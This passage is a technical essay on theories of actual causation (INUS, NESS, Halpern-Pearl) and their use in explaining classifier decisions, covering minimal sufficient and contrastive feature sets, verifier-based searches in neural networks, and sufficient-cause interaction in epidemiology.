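Now suppose the mother also throws, a moment after the prince, as Billy did. Her throw would break the jar only if the jar was still in place when her ball arrived. It wasn't, so that condition is false and can't appear in the list. Strevens makes the same point about another case, in which the mother's ball knocks the prince's badly aimed ball into the jar. The prince's throw isn't redundant there, even though her ball would have hit the jar directly if he hadn't thrown. A direct hit required that nothing get in her ball's way, and the prince's ball did.

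Strevens is less sure about overdetermination. On the simple version, two scimitars that strike an intruder's heart at the same moment both cause his death. He suggests removing unnecessary detail from each description until it says only that a scimitar struck the heart. The description would then fit either scimitar, which might explain why we are reluctant to name one as the cause. This suggestion is harder to apply to the loan, because a low income and a missed payment are different reasons for refusal.

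### When a guarantee isn't a cause

The analysis can still fail when all the conditions are true. Suppose the sultan's mother resolves to break the jar in ten minutes if it is still intact, and the prince breaks it first. Her resolution and her perfect aim together guarantee that the jar will break, but her resolution doesn't cause it to break. Halpern's example of the poisoned tea has the same structure, since the tea guarantees that Pamela will be dead but doesn't kill her.

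Effects of a common cause create another problem for the INUS analysis. Mackie discussed it using factory hooters in Manchester, and Strevens gives a version set in Istanbul. The sultan orders horns to sound at exactly the same time on the European and Asian sides of the Bosphorus. Soldiers on the Asian side always assemble when the European horn sounds, but they can't hear it and are responding to their own horn. Given this reliable pattern, the European horn is a non-redundant part of a set of facts from which it follows that the Asian soldiers assemble, so the INUS analysis counts it as a cause.

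Logic alone can even turn any event into an INUS condition. Suppose a vizier poisoned the sultan, and someone in the palace sneezed earlier that day. In the list of conditions sufficient for the sultan's death, we can replace "the vizier poisoned the sultan" with two true statements: "someone sneezed" and "either nobody sneezed or the vizier poisoned the sultan". Together they imply the poisoning, but neither does alone, so the list is no longer sufficient without the sneeze.

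Strevens fixes this by requiring causal sufficiency, which means that the effect can be derived from the conditions in steps that each correspond to part of an actual causal process. No such process leads from the European horn to the soldiers in Asia, or from a sneeze to a poisoning. The mother's resolution also fails this requirement, because it played no part in the process that broke the jar. Strevens admits that Mackie would probably have rejected this revision, because it takes causal connections as given and Mackie hoped to explain causation in terms of regularities.

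In 2011, Wright similarly distinguished sufficiency under a causal law, which runs from cause to effect, from logical sufficiency. Halpern (2008) had proposed a more formal repair in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*. A set is "strongly sufficient" if it remains sufficient when we add any other facts about what happened. In the poisoning case, one such fact is that the poison did not kill the victim. Given that fact, the poisoned tea no longer guarantees her death, because she might not have been shot.

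Halpern found that his repair could be too strict if it required a set to be sufficient in all possible circumstances. If officials might call off an election because of bad weather, no set of votes guarantees victory, so by this definition nobody's vote helped to cause the victory. He therefore also defined a version that considers only a chosen range of circumstances. Mackie's causal field limits the circumstances in much the same way.

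### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, took another approach. They kept the but-for test but changed the circumstances in which we apply it. They published a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005 after a counterexample. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then proposed a simpler version. It works as follows:

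1. Describe the situation with variables, and write an equation showing how each variable depends on the others.
2. Check that the proposed cause and the effect both happened.
3. Change the proposed cause. While doing so, you may hold any other variables at the values they actually had. Check whether the effect can disappear.
4. Check that no smaller part of the proposed cause would pass the same test.

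The last step removes unnecessary factors. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

To model the Suzy and Billy case, we need variables for the two throws, for whether each rock hits the bottle, and for whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits it. Billy's rock did not actually hit. If we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy didn't throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we suppose instead that Billy didn't throw, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle whichever other facts we hold fixed, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

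The result depends on the variables that record which rock hit. If the model contained only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy would play identical roles in it, and no definition could distinguish them. More generally, Halpern says that to argue that one thing was the cause and another was preempted, we need a variable whose value depends on which of them caused the outcome. Lawyers already argue this way. To show that A's bullet killed the victim and B's did not, they might present evidence that the bullet entered from the left.

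In the overdetermined loan, no single feature passes the third step, because the other pair of features remains complete. Low income and the missed payment pass together, as do the other three minimal contrastive sets. Each feature is therefore part of a cause but not a cause by itself. *AUDITA* (2026) proves that the parts of causes under rules of this kind are exactly the NESS causes. The earlier versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition gave the more familiar answer that a single feature can be a cause. They allowed us to suppose that the payment had not been missed, in which case the refusal depended on low income alone.

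Equations don't capture everything that affects our judgments about causes. Suppose that an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the person survives. Either the assassin's decision or the antidote was enough for survival, just as either a lightning strike or a dropped match might be enough to burn down a forest. The equations are the same, but we would call the match a cause of the fire and probably wouldn't call the antidote a cause of the survival. To account for this difference, Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are and ignores changes that lead to less normal ones. He concedes that someone could defeat any causal claim by choosing a convenient ranking. A person who explains a model's output has a similar freedom when choosing reference values.

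### NESS in equations

Beckers argues that Wright's NESS test can be combined with structural equations, even though Wright was sceptical of such formal models. He treats each equation as a collection of causal laws. One event directly NESS-causes another if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that guarantees the second event under that event's equation, and the remaining conditions in the set would not guarantee it on their own. A chain of direct causes must connect an indirect cause to its effect.

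This rules out Billy's throw as a cause. The bottle's equation includes only whether each rock hit it, and Billy's rock didn't, so no chain connects his throw to the shattering. Suzy's throw is connected because it led to her rock hitting the bottle, which led to the shattering.

But the same definition gives the wrong result if Suzy doesn't throw. Her rock then doesn't hit, which allows Billy's rock to hit and shatter the bottle. Each step, starting with Suzy not throwing, is a direct NESS-cause of the next, so her not throwing counts as a cause of the bottle shattering.

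Beckers therefore adds that an event is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have produced the same effect along the same chain or a part of it. If Suzy had thrown, her rock would have broken the bottle through a step already in the chain, whether her rock hit, so her not throwing is no longer a cause. When she does throw, the bottle would otherwise have broken only through Billy's rock, which isn't part of her chain, so her throw remains a cause. Beckers calls this the counterfactual NESS definition and uses it again in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023).

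In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), Beckers proposes that one event causes another if the second depends on the first in some suitably simplified model, such as one that leaves out a backup process. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful.

### Explanations that someone can act on

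Beckers (2022) applies these ideas to explainable AI (XAI) in *Causal Explanations and XAI*. He focuses mainly on explanations that help people decide what to do. To give such explanations, we need to know how a model's input features affect each other in the world as well as how the model uses them.

In his example, a lender adds an applicant's income to five times her savings, and approves the loan if the total is more than 225,000. Her savings equal 30% of her income plus an initial deposit. People with savings of more than 1,000,000 also rent a safety deposit box. Everyone who has a box therefore gets a loan, and some explanation methods would present the box as a sufficient reason for approval. But renting a box won't get anyone a loan. Like the two horns, the box and the approval go together because of a common cause, the applicant's savings.

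A sufficient explanation gives conditions that guarantee the output, but Beckers shows that we must also say what to leave alone. Suppose a loan applicant's income of 50,000 and initial deposit of 25,000 produce savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, which is enough for approval. If she hears only that her income and deposit are sufficient, she might spend 20,000 of her savings, and the lender would then refuse her. Beckers wants the explanation to state that it holds only if nobody interferes with the savings. He calls an explanation good if its conditions are true and neither the conditions nor the list of things to leave alone can be shortened.

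A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have changed the output. Suppose an unsuccessful applicant has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. She would need an income of just over 100,000 if her savings stayed the same, but just over 85,000 if they rose with her income in the usual way. Both answers are correct, but each is useful only if she knows which assumption it depends on.

Beckers places actual causes between these two kinds of explanation. An actual cause is part of a good sufficient explanation, and at least one alternative value could not have replaced it in an explanation at least as good. In his example, an applicant has an income of 250,000 and a deposit of 50,000. Her income guarantees approval whatever her deposit is. Her income provides no counterfactual explanation, because her deposit would have been enough even if she had earned nothing. But her income of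 250,000, as opposed to 200,000, is an actual cause of the approval, because 200,000 would not have been sufficient by itself. This is useful to know if she plans to take a lower-paid job and spend her savings.

Comparing an explanation with its alternatives also rules out some bad advice. Suppose a fire sets off the sprinklers, which put it out before the building burns down. The fire is part of a good sufficient explanation of why the building is still standing, but it isn't an actual cause, because the absence of a fire would have explained this better, without relying on the sprinklers.

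Preemption can matter for fairness too. Beckers imagines two people who screen job applicants, one of whom rejects everyone who is religious and the other everyone who isn't. A religious applicant would still have been rejected if they weren't religious, so a fairness test that checks only whether the outcome depends on religion would pass this process. On Beckers's definition, the applicant's religion is an actual cause of the rejection, through the first screener.

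These distinctions depend on some features affecting others. Beckers proves that if a causal model contains only inputs and an output, and no input affects another, the actual causes are the parts of good sufficient explanations. The four features in the original loan rule do not affect one another, so when an applicant has all four, each is an actual cause of the refusal. The NESS test gives the same answer.

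### A feature that did no work

Despite this agreement, there is a problem for stated evidence, because a program also has steps between its inputs and its output. Suppose two programs apply the original loan rule. The first always checks both pairs of features. The second checks for the missed payment and the short credit history first. If it finds both, it refuses the loan and stops. Otherwise, it checks income and debt. The programs make the same decision about all sixteen possible applicants.

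Beckers and Halpern don't discuss this example, but we can apply their definitions to the applicant who has all four features:

| What we ask | Program that checks both pairs | Program that stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Which features pass the but-for test? | None | None |
| Which are NESS causes, if we consider only inputs and output? | All four | All four |
| Which are causes or parts of causes, if we also record which check led to refusal? | All four | Missed payment and short history |

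The second program has the same structure as the Suzy and Billy case. Low income and high debt were both present, and together they were sufficient for refusal under the lender's rule. The program's check on them would have led to a refusal, but it never ran because the other check had already produced one.

If the lender's letter cites low income and high debt, it is therefore correct about what the rule guarantees but wrong about what made this program refuse the loan. No change to the applicant's features would reveal the mistake, because the first program would have responded identically. We would need the kind of evidence Halpern describes, such as a log of which check the program ran.

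A neural network usually processes all of its inputs, so preemption in a network is more likely to occur because one part suppresses another than because a check never runs. A feature might then have some effect inside the network without contributing to the output.

How much the mistake matters depends on who reads the letter. The applicant needs to know about both pairs, whichever program the lender uses. A developer tracing the source of the refusal would start with the wrong part of the program.

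## Exact minimal sufficient sets in a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. Because the computer stores the whole rule, people who explain a classifier can in principle prove that certain features guarantee its output. Mackie's fire experts, by contrast, had to judge what was sufficient for a fire without knowing every way a house can burn.

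Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define the counterpart of a causal pie for a single input. It is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. They call this minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation, and other researchers call it a prime implicant explanation or a sufficient reason. For the loan applicant with a low income (A), high debt (B), a missed payment (C) and a short credit history (D), the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C, D}.

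Unlike a causal pie, which produces a disease, a minimal sufficient set only guarantees an output. For example, {A, B} guaranteed a refusal even from the program that stopped before checking income and debt.

Ignatiev and colleagues also define a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "Why not approval?". It is a minimal contrastive set, meaning that changing the features in the set can alter the output while all other features keep their actual values, and that changing only a smaller part of the set cannot.

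### "Can change" and "must change"

The word "can" matters when a feature has many possible values. If a lender's model takes income as an amount, income alone may be a minimal contrastive set because some higher income would have led to approval, even though a rise of ten pounds a month might not have been enough.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) therefore proposes a stronger kind of explanation. It gives new values for some features, lists others that must stay as they are, and guarantees a different output whatever values the rest take. Suppose an applicant's only problems are low income and high debt. An adequate income would get her the loan today, so {A} is a minimal contrastive set. To guarantee the loan even if her debt and the length of her credit history change, she must also keep her payment record clean.

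We can find the part about the payment record by looking at the applicant she would become after the change. For that applicant, an adequate income and no missed payment together form a minimal sufficient set for approval. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that combining a minimal contrastive set with a minimal sufficient set for the changed input always yields an explanation of the stronger kind.

### Breaking every sufficient set

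The main result of the 2020 paper is that minimal sufficient sets and minimal contrastive sets determine each other. A set "hits" a collection of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them. The minimal contrastive sets are exactly the minimal sets that hit every minimal sufficient set, and the same is true with the two kinds of set swapped. The paper derives this hitting-set duality from work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, but there is also a short direct argument.

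Suppose we can change only the features in some set R. If R shares no features with some sufficient set, that set stays intact and the output can't change. Conversely, if no change to R can alter the output, then the features outside R are sufficient, and discarding any unnecessary ones leaves a minimal sufficient set that shares no features with R. So changing features in R can alter the output exactly when R contains at least one feature from every minimal sufficient set.

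A set of features S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If S shares none with some contrastive set, we can hold S fixed and get a different output by changing the features in that contrastive set, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some change to features outside S alters the output, and the changed features include a minimal contrastive set that has no features in common with S.

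In the loan example, a contrastive set must contain A or B to hit {A, B}, and C or D to hit {C, D}. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}. The minimal sets that hit all four of these are the original {A, B} and {C, D}. A set without A needs C to hit {A, C} and D to hit {A, D}. A set without B needs C and D to hit {B, C} and {B, D}. In both cases {C, D} is enough, because it hits all four. Any other set contains both A and B, and {A, B} hits all four by itself.

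Preventing a disease in one person likewise requires removing at least one slice from every pie that the person would otherwise complete.

The duality can also reveal that a list of explanations is incomplete. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook model that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "skip" if the text is long, or if it is a short follow-up by an unknown author, and otherwise "read". For a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, they give "short" and "new thread" as the only minimal sufficient set. If that were right, changing only the thread could change the prediction. But the model also predicts "read" for a short follow-up by a known author. They missed a second minimal sufficient set, "short" and "known author", which is easy to overlook because the model doesn't use the author when the thread is new.

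### Which features belong to some set

A feature belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal contrastive set. *AUDITA* proves this for any collection of minimal sufficient sets.

If a feature belongs to a minimal contrastive set, then some minimal sufficient set contains that feature and no other member of the contrastive set. Otherwise, we could drop the feature and the remaining set would still be contrastive.

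For the other direction, take low income (A) in the version of the loan rule that also refuses anyone with an undischarged bankruptcy (E). An applicant with all five features has the minimal sufficient sets {A, B}, {C, D} and {E}. No minimal sufficient set lies inside another, so each of the other two has a member outside {A, B}. We can pick C and E, which together with A hit all three sets. Of these, only A is in {A, B}, so A stays when we remove any superfluous features, and {A, C, E} is a minimal contrastive set.

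A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. This definition is fairly robust, because we get the same features whether we ask what guarantees the output or what could change it. The number of sets can still differ greatly between the two questions. If an output's minimal sufficient sets are ten pairs with no feature in common, it has 1,024 minimal contrastive sets of ten features each.

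### Where the NESS test fits

*AUDITA* uses this proof to analyse accidents. The system is meant to work out which AI agents and people were responsible when a group of machines causes harm, such as an injury to a worker. Its model of an incident has a yes-or-no variable for each command sent and for each required command not sent, such as an order to halt. It finds minimal causes with the newer Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets us hold some variables at their actual values while changing the proposed cause.

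By Proposition S1, if the model is monotone, the members of its minimal causes are exactly the NESS causes. "Monotone" means that an additional command or omission can never prevent the harm.

In a monotone model, holding other variables fixed has no benefit. Removing a command can only switch further things off, so holding one of those things at its actual value can only help preserve the harm. The test for a cause therefore reduces to whether the harm disappears when we remove the proposed cause. A set passes this test exactly when it hits every minimal sufficient set. The NESS causes are the members of the minimal sufficient sets, and we have just seen that these are also the members of the minimal hitting sets.

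The proposition is about incidents, but the same reasoning applies to the lender's rule because its four features are independent and can only count against an applicant.

A rule that refuses people with low incomes unless they have a guarantor is not monotone, because a guarantor can prevent a refusal. We can often make such a rule monotone by renaming the feature. If the feature is "no guarantor", it can only count against the applicant, and *AUDITA* treats missing halt orders in the same way. Renaming doesn't work for a model that flags a joint application when exactly one of two spouses reports a shared debt. The second spouse's report removes the flag if the first has reported the debt and triggers it if the first has not, so the report's effect has no consistent direction under either name. The hitting-set duality still holds for this model, but Proposition S1 doesn't cover it.

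The proposition also doesn't cover preemption. Suzy's rock prevents Billy's from hitting the bottle, which is why it helped to hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit. *AUDITA* deals with preemption before it looks for causes. It searches the record for evidence that each command's effect occurred and reached the outcome, and discards commands that lack this evidence. If we applied the proposition to the lender's program that stops early, it would count all four features as causes unless we had first used a log to rule out the check that never ran.

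### Finding one set by dropping features

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, describe the usual way to find a minimal sufficient set:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its actual value.
2. Choose a feature, and check whether the output is still guaranteed if this feature and all those already dropped are free to vary.
3. If it is, drop the feature for good. If not, keep it. Then move on to the next feature.

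For a neural network, a program called a verifier does this check. It tries either to prove that no permitted change alters the output or to find one that does.

The final set is minimal because each feature in it was indispensable when the procedure checked it, and the set has only shrunk since then, so each feature is still indispensable. The procedure needs only one check per feature.

But the set we find depends on the order in which we test the features. If we test the four loan features in the order A, B, C, D, we can drop A and B, because C and D still guarantee a refusal. We then have to keep C and D. If we test C and D first, we get {A, B}. A lender that tested the features in a different order for each of two identical applicants could therefore send them different explanations, both provably correct.

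We can't save time by testing each feature separately and dropping all those that pass. Each of the four loan features can be dropped alone, because one pair stays intact and still guarantees the refusal, but dropping all four removes that guarantee. Overdetermination is therefore a practical problem for the search as well as a conceptual one for the but-for test.

### Why the smallest set is harder to find

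For the applicant who also has an undischarged bankruptcy, the same procedure finds the smallest set, {E}, only if it drops a feature from each pair before it tests E. If either pair is still complete, it drops E. After any run, a different order might yield a smaller set, and trying every subset is rarely practical because thirty features have more than a billion subsets.

The duality allows a more selective search. We collect minimal contrastive sets as we find them and always test a smallest set that hits all those found so far. If that set is sufficient, no sufficient set is smaller, because every sufficient set must hit every contrastive set. If it isn't sufficient, some change outside it alters the output, which gives us another contrastive set to add.

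For the applicant with five features, the search might start with the empty set, which is not sufficient and leads us to {A, C, E}. We try {A}, which fails and leads to {B, C, E}. We then try {C}, which fails and leads to {A, D, E}. E is the only feature in all three of these sets, so we try {E}, and it is sufficient. We have tested four of the 32 possible sets, but in the worst case the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features.

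Complexity theory suggests that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in existing methods. Suppose we want a sufficient set of at most five features, meaning that fixing their values keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take. There are many candidate sets, and for a neural network, checking even one can take exponential time. Complexity theorists place the combined problem in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Under standard assumptions, every method needs exponentially many verifier checks in the worst case for a general neural network.

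### Networks that add up separate scores

Bassan and colleagues found an exception. In a neural additive model, a separate small network turns each feature into a score, and the model adds up the scores:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *b* is a constant, and the output depends on whether the total reaches zero.

Suppose an applicant's total is 11 points above the threshold, and varying the four features within their permitted ranges can lower it by at most 8, 5, 4 and 1 points. Together, the features we drop must not be able to lower the total by more than 11 points. If we start with the smallest effects, we can drop the 1, the 4 and the 5, which add up to 10, and keep only the 8. If we start with the largest, we drop the 8, have to keep the 5 and the 4, and can then drop the 1. Both resulting sets are minimal, but the first has one feature and the second has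 two.

Dropping the features with the smallest effects first always leads to a smallest set, because the effects simply add up. The method only has to bound each feature's largest possible effect closely enough to rank the features, and can then find the cut-off with a few checks of the whole model. On three datasets, Bassan and colleagues compared it with the one-at-a-time procedure:

| Dataset | Smallest set | One at a time, in listed order | One at a time, ordered by sensitivity |
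|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| Home equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

A smallest set can't be larger than the others, so comparing sizes mainly shows how much longer an explanation gets when the features are considered in a poor order. On the breast cancer data, an explanation with no superfluous features was still about four times as long as the smallest one. The new method was faster on two of the datasets but slower on the home equity loans.

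The same paper shows that replacing proof with sampling makes the results unreliable. With 1,000 evenly spaced test values in place of a verifier, the search took only five to seven seconds and returned even smaller sets. But only 31% of these sets on the credit data, and 25% on the home equity data, were actually sufficient.

An additive model can't represent the lender's rule, in which low income matters only in combination with high debt. Adding four separate scores can't produce a refusal for both {A, B} and {C, D} and an approval for both {A, C} and {B, D}, because the two pairs of sets have the same total. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that if each small network may read several features, finding a smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for general networks. This holds even if no small network reads more than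 some fixed number of features.

They also found that if the features fall into small groups that don't interact with each other, treating each group as a single component still finds a smallest set with relatively few checks. They tested this on nine datasets with models that allow pairs of features to interact. On German credit data, the smallest sets contained 31% of the features on average and took 216 seconds to find. The one-at-a-time procedure kept 66% of the features and took 3,064 seconds when it checked them in the listed order, or 55% and 1,620 seconds when it ordered them by sensitivity. The new method gave smaller sets on all nine datasets and was the fastest on seven.

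### How far proofs reach in ordinary networks

Most neural networks have no additive structure, so researchers generally look for a minimal set rather than the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search by dropping many features at once. It calculates a cautious upper limit on the combined effect of a batch of features, which avoids the mistake of testing them separately. Because the limit is cautious, the method may keep some unnecessary features, which a slower, exact search can then remove.

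De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, still test difficult features one at a time, but reuse work from earlier checks and test features in batches where that is quicker. When a check runs out of time, they label the feature "unknown" and continue to let it vary while they test other features. Earlier methods put such a feature into the explanation, as if they had shown that it was needed.

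Both papers include results for images of handwritten digits, in which each of the 784 pixels is a feature:

| Network | Source | Permitted change in each pixel | Average set | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 20 hidden units | Boumazouza and colleagues | 0.05 | 224 pixels | 14 seconds |
| Small convolutional | Boumazouza and colleagues | 0.05 | 114 pixels | 34 seconds |
| Convolutional, about 25,000 units | De Palma and colleagues | 0.25 | 255 pixels, 94 of them unknown | 10 minutes |
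| Convolutional, about 230,000 units | De Palma and colleagues | 0.25 | 457 pixels, 249 of them unknown | 74 minutes |

The networks and permitted changes differ, so the table doesn't show which method is better. Boumazouza and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, VERIX+, on four networks. Theirs was faster on all four, though barely on one, and found smaller sets on three. On the fourth, a fully connected network that recognises traffic signs, its sets were slightly larger (333 features against 313), but it took 9 seconds instead of 56.

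De Palma and colleagues' figures for the two larger networks come from only ten and three images respectively. Without the "unknown" category, the largest network took about four hours per digit and more than seven hours per photograph of an object. In these runs, the verifier found no change that altered the output, so every feature in the explanations was there because a check had run out of time. The sets were provably sufficient, but the runs did not show that any part of them was needed.

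Even with the new category, more than half of the 457 pixels are unknown. The other 207 have not been shown to be necessary in the way that slices of a pie are. For each one, the verifier found a change involving that pixel that altered the output, but the unknown pixels were also free to vary. If a better verifier could determine which of the unknown pixels are needed, some of the 207 might turn out to be superfluous.

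Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network that classifies photographs of 1,024 pixels, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. Repeated batch dropping released an average of 476 pixels in about 32 minutes per image, so the explanation still contained more than half the image. They report that their full procedure released fewer pixels, 241 on average, even though its extra steps should only release more. The two averages may not cover the same images.

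All of these networks are far smaller than a large language model, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. A later section describes language models that search for minimal sets in their own written reasoning, without this kind of proof.

### What a small permitted change leaves out

The proofs for neural networks also guarantee less than the definition at the start of this section requires, because they let the other features change only by a limited amount. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white and the permitted change is 0.05, a black pixel can become only a very dark grey.

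A set that is sufficient under this restriction may be far too small to guarantee the output in general. If no permitted change to the whole image alters the label "7", the minimal sufficient set is empty, because no pixels need to be fixed. Boumazouza and colleagues excluded such images from their averages. In one of Refaeli and colleagues' experiments on breast cancer data, the sets contained 1.6% of the features on average, which is less than one feature, so many of them must have been empty.

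An empty set means that the output is stable near this input, not that the model ignored the image. These explanations are therefore better suited to showing which pixels make an output fragile than to showing why the model classified the image as a 7 rather than a 1. To explain the classification, we would need to consider images that look quite different from this one.

### Inputs that cannot occur

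Letting the other features take any value creates the opposite problem. Most combinations of pixel values look like random noise, and many combinations of personal details describe nobody. A sufficient set has to guarantee the output for all these combinations too, so it may include features that are needed only to rule out impossible inputs.

*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) gives a small example. A model outputs 1 if at least one of two features equals 1. When both equal 0, the output is 0, and the only minimal sufficient set contains both features. But suppose the first feature can never equal 1 while the second equals 0. Then the second feature's value of 0 is enough to guarantee an output of 0, because the first feature must also be 0.

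The obvious remedy is to state the constraints and require the guarantee to hold only for inputs that satisfy them. Cooper and Amgoud show that every ordinary minimal sufficient set then contains a set that is minimal under the constraints, so adding constraints can shorten an explanation and never requires a longer one. Their results are theoretical and don't measure how much shorter explanations would become on real data.

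Refaeli and colleagues sometimes make the opposite trade, accepting sets that may be larger for a faster search. For models with interacting features, they define a stricter kind of sufficiency that lets the same feature take different values in different parts of the model, which no real input could do. A set must therefore remain sufficient across more impossible inputs than under the ordinary definition, so it can include features that aren't needed. The method was usually faster, but it produced the smallest average sets on only four of the nine datasets.

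Constraints can also produce explanations that cite a feature the model never uses. Suppose a model uses only one feature, and a constraint ensures that a second feature can equal 0 only when the first does. When both equal 0, either feature's value is enough to guarantee the output. Cooper and Amgoud call the explanation that cites the second feature superfluous. It resembles the safety deposit box that guaranteed a loan approval without helping anyone get one.

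There can be many such explanations. In another of their examples, a model again uses only one feature, which equals 1 exactly when enough of the others do. If there are 20 other features, all equal to 1, and the threshold is 10, then any 10 of the 20 form a minimal sufficient set. That gives 184,756 explanations that cite only features the model doesn't use, in addition to the one that cites the feature it uses.

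Cooper and Amgoud solve this by preferring explanations that cover more of the possible inputs. The feature that the model uses guarantees the output for every possible input in which it equals 1. Each group of 10 covers only some of those inputs, so it is rejected. But finding explanations under constraints takes much more computation. Checking only a sample of the possible inputs takes less, but the explanations are then no longer guaranteed to be coherent with each other.

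Suppose the lender measures debt relative to income, so that everyone with a low income also has high debt. Low income is then sufficient by itself for the applicant with all four features. {A} and {A, B} cover exactly the same possible applicants, so coverage gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The shorter explanation is enough for an applicant who wants to know which people the lender refuses. But a developer who took it to mean that the model ignores debt would be wrong, because the rule still requires both features.

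## What behaviour can and cannot show about mechanisms

A minimal sufficient set identifies inputs that guarantee an output, but not how the classifier gets from one to the other. Epidemiologists rarely see the whole mechanism of a disease and cannot rerun a person's life with different exposures, so they have closely studied how much we can learn about a mechanism when we see only how the outcome varies with the conditions.

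### Potential outcomes

Suppose we want to know how smoking and alcohol affect whether one person develops cancer by a certain date. There are four combinations of the two exposures, and under each one the person either would or would not develop cancer by then. These four outcomes are the person's potential outcomes, written *D*₁₁ (smoking and alcohol), *D*₁₀ (smoking only), *D*₀₁ (alcohol only) and *D*₀₀ (neither). Each equals 1 if the person would get cancer and 0 if not.

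We can observe at most one of the four potential outcomes for any person. If someone smokes and drinks, we observe *D*₁₁ but not the other three. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* therefore treats estimating causal effects as a missing-data problem.

Even if we knew all of a person's potential outcomes, we might not be able to draw the person's causal pies, because several sets of pies often fit the same outcomes. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General Theory for Interactions in Sufficient Cause Models with Dichotomous Exposures*, prove that at least one set fits any pattern of potential outcomes. We can construct such a set by drawing a separate pie for each combination of exposures that leads to the disease.

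In one of their examples, a person may have any of three exposures, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The person would get the disease only with 2 alone, 3 alone, 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or all three. A pie containing 2 and the absence of 3, and another containing 3 and the absence of 2, account for every case of disease except the one with all three exposures. To cover that case, we can add either a pie containing 1 and 2 or a pie containing 1 and 3. Either addition fits all the potential outcomes, so those outcomes don't show whether exposure 1 works with exposure 2 or with exposure 3.

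Researchers generally cannot identify the pies from ordinary health data alone, because many patterns of potential outcomes fit the same data and many sets of pies fit the same potential outcomes.

### When two causes must share a pie

Two exposures have a sufficient cause interaction if every set of pies that fits the potential outcomes includes at least one pie containing both exposures.

Smoking and alcohol interact if even one person would get cancer with both exposures but not with either one alone (*D*₁₁ = 1, *D*₁₀ = 0 and *D*₀₁ = 0). When this person smokes and drinks, some pie must be complete. If that pie didn't contain alcohol, it would still be complete when the person smoked without drinking, and the person would get cancer from smoking alone. Since that doesn't happen, the pie must contain alcohol. By the same argument, it must also contain smoking.

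If no one would get cancer with both smoking and alcohol but not with only one of them, we can always draw the pies so that the two exposures never appear in the same pie. For example, if someone would get cancer from smoking whether or not they drank, a pie containing smoking and that person's other susceptibilities covers both situations without including alcohol.

Nobody can observe *D*₁₁, *D*₁₀ and *D*₀₁ in the same person, but the risks in a population can reveal that a person with this pattern exists. Suppose there were none. Then everyone who would get cancer with both exposures would also get it with at least one alone, so *D*₁₁ could never be greater than *D*₁₀ + *D*₀₁ for anyone. The same would hold for the averages. If *p*₁₁, *p*₁₀, *p*₀₁ and *p*₀₀ are the population's risks under the four combinations, *p*₁₁ could not be greater than *p*₁₀ + *p*₀₁. There must therefore be an interaction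 if

*p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ > 0

A less demanding test is available if we can assume that neither exposure ever prevents the disease in anyone. Only six kinds of people are then possible:

| When the person would get cancer | *D*₁₁ | *D*₁₀ | *D*₀₁ | *D*₀₀ | *D*₁₁ − *D*₁₀ − *D*₀₁ + *D*₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only with both exposures | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whenever they smoke | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
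| Whenever they drink | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With either exposure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is positive only for people who need both exposures. Under this assumption, there must be an interaction if

*p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀ > 0

In Rothman and Greenland's hypothetical data, the cancer rates per 100,000 person-years are 12 with both smoking and alcohol, 4 with smoking only, 3 with alcohol only and 1 with neither. These rates are low enough to treat as risks over one year. The more demanding test gives 12 − 4 − 3 = 5, and the other gives 5 + 1 = 6. Smoking and alcohol therefore interact in this example, even if each sometimes prevents cancer.

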